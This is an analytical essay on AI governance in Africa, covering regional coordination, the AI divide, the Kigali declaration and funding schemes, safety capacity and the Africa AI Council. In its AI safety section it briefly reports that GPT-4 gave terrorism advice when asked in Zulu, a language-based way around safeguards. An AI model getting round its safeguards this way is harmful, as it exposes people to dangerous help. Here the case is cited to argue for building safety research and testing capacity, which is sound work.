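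Okolo describes that competition in more detail in her own essay of April 2026. China's influence comes largely through infrastructure. Huawei, for example, has pledged more than $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories. Western governments have focused more on research, ethics and regulation. A British-led programme announced in 2023, with £80 million in pledges, aimed to help at least ten African countries draft AI laws, though Okolo found few updates on its progress. The United States does less than European countries to build AI capacity, and it has dismantled its aid agency, USAID.

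Okolo warns that seeking partnerships with outside powers risks "intraregional fragmentation", and recommends collective approaches to computing, scientific training and regulation. The risk is plausible, since neighbouring states could commit to incompatible systems or promise different things to different donors. But she does not show that African AI rules have already fragmented in this way. A donor that helps several countries write laws might even make those laws more alike.

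Okolo, Abiero and Musoni advise working on institutions, regional coordination, accountability and data infrastructure at the same time. This is sensible in principle, because rules do little without regulators, and regulators need data and equipment. It is also demanding, and in the 2024 podcast Okolo doubted that many governments had the capacity to deal with education, health care, conflict and technology all at once. Regional bodies could take on some of the work if they divided it among themselves.

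### Overlapping regional efforts

AI policy is fragmented within the African Union as well as between its members. In *Strategic paradox*, the Bennett School's study of the Union's documents, Turobov (2025) found "overlapping drafts" and fragmented coordination on AI within the Union itself. For example, AUDA-NEPAD and the Commission worked in parallel on a continental strategy. Okolo's proposed harmonisation body might reduce this duplication, but only if existing bodies gave up some of their work to it.

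Turobov also found only scattered references to China, the United States and Europe in the documents. This is consistent with Okolo, Abiero and Musoni's account of foreign influence, because the Union has diplomatic reasons not to name the powers it deals with, and a foreign-funded data centre can limit a government's choices without being mentioned in a policy text.

The EAC has made the most visible regional progress. In May 2026 it was still finalising an AI strategy for 2026–2031, meant to align national efforts, according to EAC Germany's *EAC in the Global AI Discourse* (2026). The Observer's *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026) reports that ministers responsible for education, science and technology adopted the strategy in Kampala at a meeting on 27–31 October and approved a regional network of universities working on AI. On 17 November, however, Whitehead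 still described the strategy as a draft before ministers. The Observer's report is probably right, because it is more specific about the decision, but another ministerial body may still have to approve the text.

Adoption alone will not produce similar rules. At the same meeting, the ministers asked member states only to "consider" adding a common AI course to university degrees. They also noted that some universities had not fully carried out an EAC directive to charge students from other member states the same fees as local students. If the bloc struggles to enforce a rule on tuition, it will find common AI standards even harder to enforce.

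The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a trade bloc of 21 states, aims more explicitly to harmonise AI policies, standards and regulations. Whitehead (2026), in *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States*, reports that COMESA's consultations on national strategies began with Kenya and Zambia. Okolo and Raji had already listed both countries in July 2025 as having AI strategies or draft policies. COMESA may therefore have to reconcile documents that governments have already written, which is harder than agreeing on common terms beforehand.

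Smart Africa, an alliance of African countries, international organisations and companies, has worked on a model policy that governments could adapt. It discussed the text with African officials in Geneva in July 2025 and planned to launch it in Conakry that November, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *What's Next for Africa's AI Future?* (2025). It is unclear whether the launch went ahead. A template could save small ministries a lot of drafting, but governments would have to make it consistent with the Continental AI Strategy and any regional guidance. Kenya, which belongs to both the EAC and COMESA, might have two sets of regional guidance to consider.

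Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* argues for working through several institutions at once, including regional blocs, payment systems and sector regulators. It suggests shared standards for public procurement and common minimum rules on data. States could agree on procurement standards before they had similar AI laws. For instance, several health ministries could require the same accuracy tests before buying diagnostic software, so that a company selling to all of them would need to pass only one set.

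## Africa's place in global AI governance

African governments can agree among themselves on what software to buy, but foreign companies design most of it and foreign governments lead most of the talks on how to govern it. Okolo and Raji attribute this to what they call the AI divide, the inequality between countries in education, research, computing power and investment. They argue that the divide leaves disadvantaged countries with little influence over the rules.

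### From the AI divide to the rules

Okolo and Raji's argument starts with education. Where schools are poor and universities lack AI courses, few people become specialists, and many of those who do move abroad for better pay and equipment. A few countries therefore produce most of the leading models, and other countries have to use these models even when they work poorly in local languages. The developers' choices become de facto standards. Their home governments also have the experts and money to organise summits and draft principles. Okolo and Raji think this influence reinforces these countries' technical lead, which makes the gap hard to close.

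Africa is far behind in internet access and computing capacity. In 2023 about 37 percent of Africans used the internet, against 67 percent of people worldwide. The United States had almost half of the world's data centres in 2025, whereas the Stimson Center put Africa's share at 2 percent in May 2026. Okolo and Raji also cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027. The help available to African developers is far smaller. According to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026), 130 African innovators will share 1.5 million hours on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, through a programme with the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca. That averages about 11,500 hours each, equivalent to running one chip continuously for sixteen months.

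Technical strength and influence over rules are less closely linked than Okolo and Raji suggest. They report that China held 69.7 percent of AI patents in 2023 and the United States 14.2 percent, yet they name the United States and the EU as the leaders in regulation. Much of the EU's influence comes from the size of its market, through the Brussels Effect. So a country without leading AI companies can still influence the rules if it has a large market and enough officials to write and enforce them. Few African states have both, which strengthens the case for acting together.

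### Taking part in international forums

Okolo and Raji argue that Global Majority countries should help originate agreements, rather than only attend meetings on the sidelines or sign agreements that others have drafted.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. By July 2025 the treaty had 16 signatories, none of them from the Global Majority. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating and drafting it, so they may have influenced it without signing. Okolo and Raji name no African country among the signatories or the negotiators. African states may still be able to join, because the treaty is open to countries outside Europe, but they would be accepting a finished text.

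Egypt is the only African country among the non-members that Okolo and Raji list as adhering to the AI principles the OECD issued in 2019. The principles may have influenced other African governments indirectly, since some of the continental strategy's drafters met the OECD in March 2024. UNESCO, which issued its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, has a much broader membership of 194 states, including many from the Global Majority.

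Okolo and Raji see "a glaring absence of Global Majority leadership" in the early AI summits, which the United Kingdom, South Korea and France led. They were more hopeful about India, which hosted the next summit in February 2026, and about South Africa's presidency of the G20. At the G20 summit in South Africa, leaders welcomed an AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform to expand access to computing power and training, according to WeeTracker's *First G20 Summit On African Soil Delivers USD 100 M Startup Fund*. This suggests a host can put African needs on the agenda, though the initiative creates no rules.

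### The Kigali summit and the $60 billion fund

Rwanda hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali on 3–4 April 2025, with the World Economic Forum as a partner. More than 2,000 delegates came from almost 100 countries. Okolo and Raji welcome the summit as a change from the usual European venues.

African ministers and officials signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at the summit. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed it, as did the Union and Smart Africa. AI Expo Africa's copy of the text, *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists 52 states, possibly because three more signed later. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania are not on the list.

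The signatories promised shared computing infrastructure, open African datasets, better AI education and "Africa-first" procurement. They also endorsed an African scientific panel on AI and national policies aligned with the Continental AI Strategy. By Okolo and Raji's standard, the declaration is a better form of participation than Egypt's adherence to the OECD principles, because African governments originated the text. But most of the declaration concerns Africa's own AI industry. It acknowledges the outcomes of the British, South Korean and French summits without proposing changes to them, and it creates no duties for foreign companies or governments.

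The largest promise in the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence was a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would combine public, private and philanthropic money. The signatories wrote that the fund "will be established", but a speaker quoted in The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means* described it more cautiously as an ambition to raise the money. Nine months later, the fund was still largely a plan, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). It had no binding formula for contributions, no public timetable, and no agreed division of the cost between governments, development banks and investors. It is unclear whether the fund has raised any money since.

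Two other funding schemes have appeared in the meantime. allAfrica's *African Development Bank and UNDP Advance Ai 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) describes a plan to mobilise $1 billion a year for a decade. The partners launched it in February 2026 and were still moving "from launch to delivery" in October. Whitehead's *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front* (2026) reports that in November Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the bank, proposed a separate $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort. Both schemes appear to be separate from the Kigali fund, but their sponsors may be competing for some of the same donors and investors.

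### Expertise in AI safety

A month after the Kigali summit, Okolo published a paper with Joanna Wiaterek, co-founder of the Centre for AI Security and Access, and Cecil Abungu, a doctoral student at Cambridge. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, expect the risks of advanced AI to fall disproportionately on the continent, for three main reasons:

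- **Language:** models work less well in African languages and produce more false claims in them. Their safeguards are also easier to bypass. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu.
- **Preparation:** criminals and hostile states may do most damage where governments are least ready for attacks on infrastructure or for disinformation, such as the AI-generated avatars that spread false claims in Burkina Faso.
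- **Exclusion:** African experts have little part in international safety discussions, so the resulting safeguards may not fit African conditions. Competition may also lead the main AI powers to neglect safeguards.

The language argument has the most direct evidence, though the Zulu example concerns an old model. The argument about preparation is plausible for fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation. It does not apply to human extinction, which the three also mention, because extinction would affect every region equally.

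They want Africa to have its own researchers, evidence on local harms, and methods for testing models, including red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave before criminals do. They call this "sovereign" capacity, but they also want African experts to contribute to international projects instead of relying on foreign assessments.

Their main proposal is for the Africa AI Council, an advisory body that Smart Africa was then setting up, to convene a temporary working group on AI safety and security made up of experts already working in Africa. The group would develop a common regional position, advise the Council and represent it abroad. It would also prepare a permanent task force to check whether models in use meet safety standards and to study risks in particular countries. They argue that a regional body could start sooner than national ones, which may take two years or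 more to build. Once countries had their own safety units, the task force would become a forum for sharing knowledge.

They cite Africa's "exclusion" from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example of the need for representation. The word is too strong, since Kenya was a founding member of the network in November 2024. Their broader point about capacity is sound. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, August 2025) found no dedicated AI safety institute on the continent, and only 26.8 percent of the states it measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Wiaterek and Abungu also co-wrote that paper, so its recommendation of an African safety institute is not fully independent support for their earlier proposal.

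The Continental AI Strategy already calls on the AU Commission to hold an annual conference on AI safety and security and to set up an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security. The conference would let governments, companies and researchers exchange experience, but a yearly meeting cannot test models as they come into use. The expert group would cover a narrower subject than the proposed working group. The strategy's military concerns include autonomous weapons and systems that wrongly predict an attack, leading each side to raise its defences in response to the other.

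A third proposal in the strategy is more like the task force. Under it, the Union would designate a centre of excellence to analyse risks to the digital sphere, political systems and critical infrastructure. The centre would be under the Union, while the task force would be under a council led by Smart Africa. One organisation could do both jobs, but only if the two bodies agreed on who would run it. It is unclear whether the conference or the expert group has started. Segun and colleagues were still recommending an annual AU-level safety forum a year after the Executive Council endorsed the strategy, which suggests that the conference was not yet well established.

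### The Africa AI Council

Smart Africa's board formally established the Africa AI Council in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Seven of its 15 members are government ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight are independent members and include researchers and business leaders, among them senior staff of Google and Microsoft. The Council makes recommendations but cannot impose rules.

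The Council's two corporate members know the technology and may bring investment. They also work for companies that sell AI and cloud services to African governments, so they have an interest in what the Council recommends on procurement and regulation. Okolo and Raji want governments to stop large AI companies from sidelining their countries' needs. Two of 15 seats do not give the companies control, but the Council would be more credible if it published its advice and its members' conflicts of interest.

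The Council has shown few concrete results. It held its first in-person meeting beside a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona. In *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, Wolfenden (2026) reports progress on policy coordination, training and partnerships but gives no specific decisions. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched a network of experts to help the Council's six working groups. The groups cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance (Africapreneurs, *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective*, 2026), but none is dedicated to safety and security. The governance group could take up the subject, but the Council does not seem to have adopted the separate group that Wiaterek and colleagues proposed.

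### What a common position can achieve

A common African position may have little influence if African countries depend on others for computing power and money and have no binding rules of their own. An AI company can ignore a declaration that carries no penalty, and a foreign government can draw a country away from the common position by offering it a data centre.

In her September 2024 TIME profile, Okolo told Chow that AI could help African development, but she worried that competition might prolong neo-colonial practices and leave African governments less free to make their own choices. The profile does not specify which competition she meant. Her later essay on the rivalry between China and Western countries describes one way this could happen, as governments come to rely on a particular power for infrastructure or policy advice. At a February 2026 roundtable, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology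 envoy, voiced similar fears about dependency and the extraction of African data, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026).

Okolo and Raji end their chapter with recommendations, some of which would reduce this dependence. They want governments to pay for travel to negotiations and for local policy research, partly through "AI development bonds" that a specialised body would issue. Bonds could provide steady funding, but someone has to repay them, and News Ghana reports that more than 20 African countries are in debt distress or at high risk of it. Okolo and Raji also want regional working groups with real decision-making power and rotating leadership of international forums. The countries that lead those forums now would have to agree to share control.

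Okolo and Raji's proposal on technical standards looks more achievable. Working groups would study how standards can suit places with poor internet access or different approaches to privacy. African engineers have direct experience of these problems, so their advice could be useful even to countries with far more computing power. They would need to join the groups while the standards were still drafts. Okolo and Raji also propose measuring how far international initiatives include Global Majority countries, with regular reviews and a way for those countries to raise complaints.

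African countries have the best prospects for collective action in bodies where each state has one vote. They hold 54 of the 193 seats in the UN General Assembly. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, sees the continental strategy as a way to express shared priorities and coordinate positions before negotiations reach their final stages. The makeup of the UN's new scientific panel on AI gives some support to this view. The Stimson Center counts eight Africans among the panel's 40 members, a share close to Africa's 18 percent of the world's population and far above its share of data centres. IDRC, a Canadian research funder, reports that three of the panel's members lead AI laboratories at public universities in sub-Saharan Africa. The panel assesses evidence and does not make rules, so its members can inform governments but have less influence over what governments must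 do.

Africans also gained eight seats on the new AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda became a co-chair (Whitehead, 2026, *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*).

The African Union may have a better chance of influencing binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Stimson Center recommends that it join UN discussions on these weapons, citing the use of armed drones in Libya, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan. A weapons treaty needs broad support among states, so a united African group could matter even without advanced AI companies. It would have much less power to make a company change a commercial model, unless its members were willing to withhold contracts or pass laws.

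### The United Nations dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, was a recent test of these arguments. Government representatives met researchers, companies and civil society groups. According to Spiniello, the organisers wanted to include countries with less AI capacity, which had previously had limited influence on the debate. African states also helped create the forum, which grew out of the 2024 UN negotiations on digital cooperation. The AU Commission had prepared the continental strategy as an advocacy tool for those negotiations.

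African organisations tried to influence the agenda beforehand. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research centre, asked for attention to deepfakes, election integrity and AI-related violence against women in its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*. It also wanted training for the public and government staff, and meetings in places that African participants could easily reach. The choice of Geneva did not meet that last request, which echoed a complaint in the continental strategy.

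Okolo and Raji's chapter describes the situation in July 2025, a year before the Dialogue, so it does not assess that meeting. By their criteria, the Dialogue improved on the OECD and the Council of Europe in who could attend, but attendance alone would not be enough. It is unclear how far African delegations changed the meeting's agenda or conclusions.
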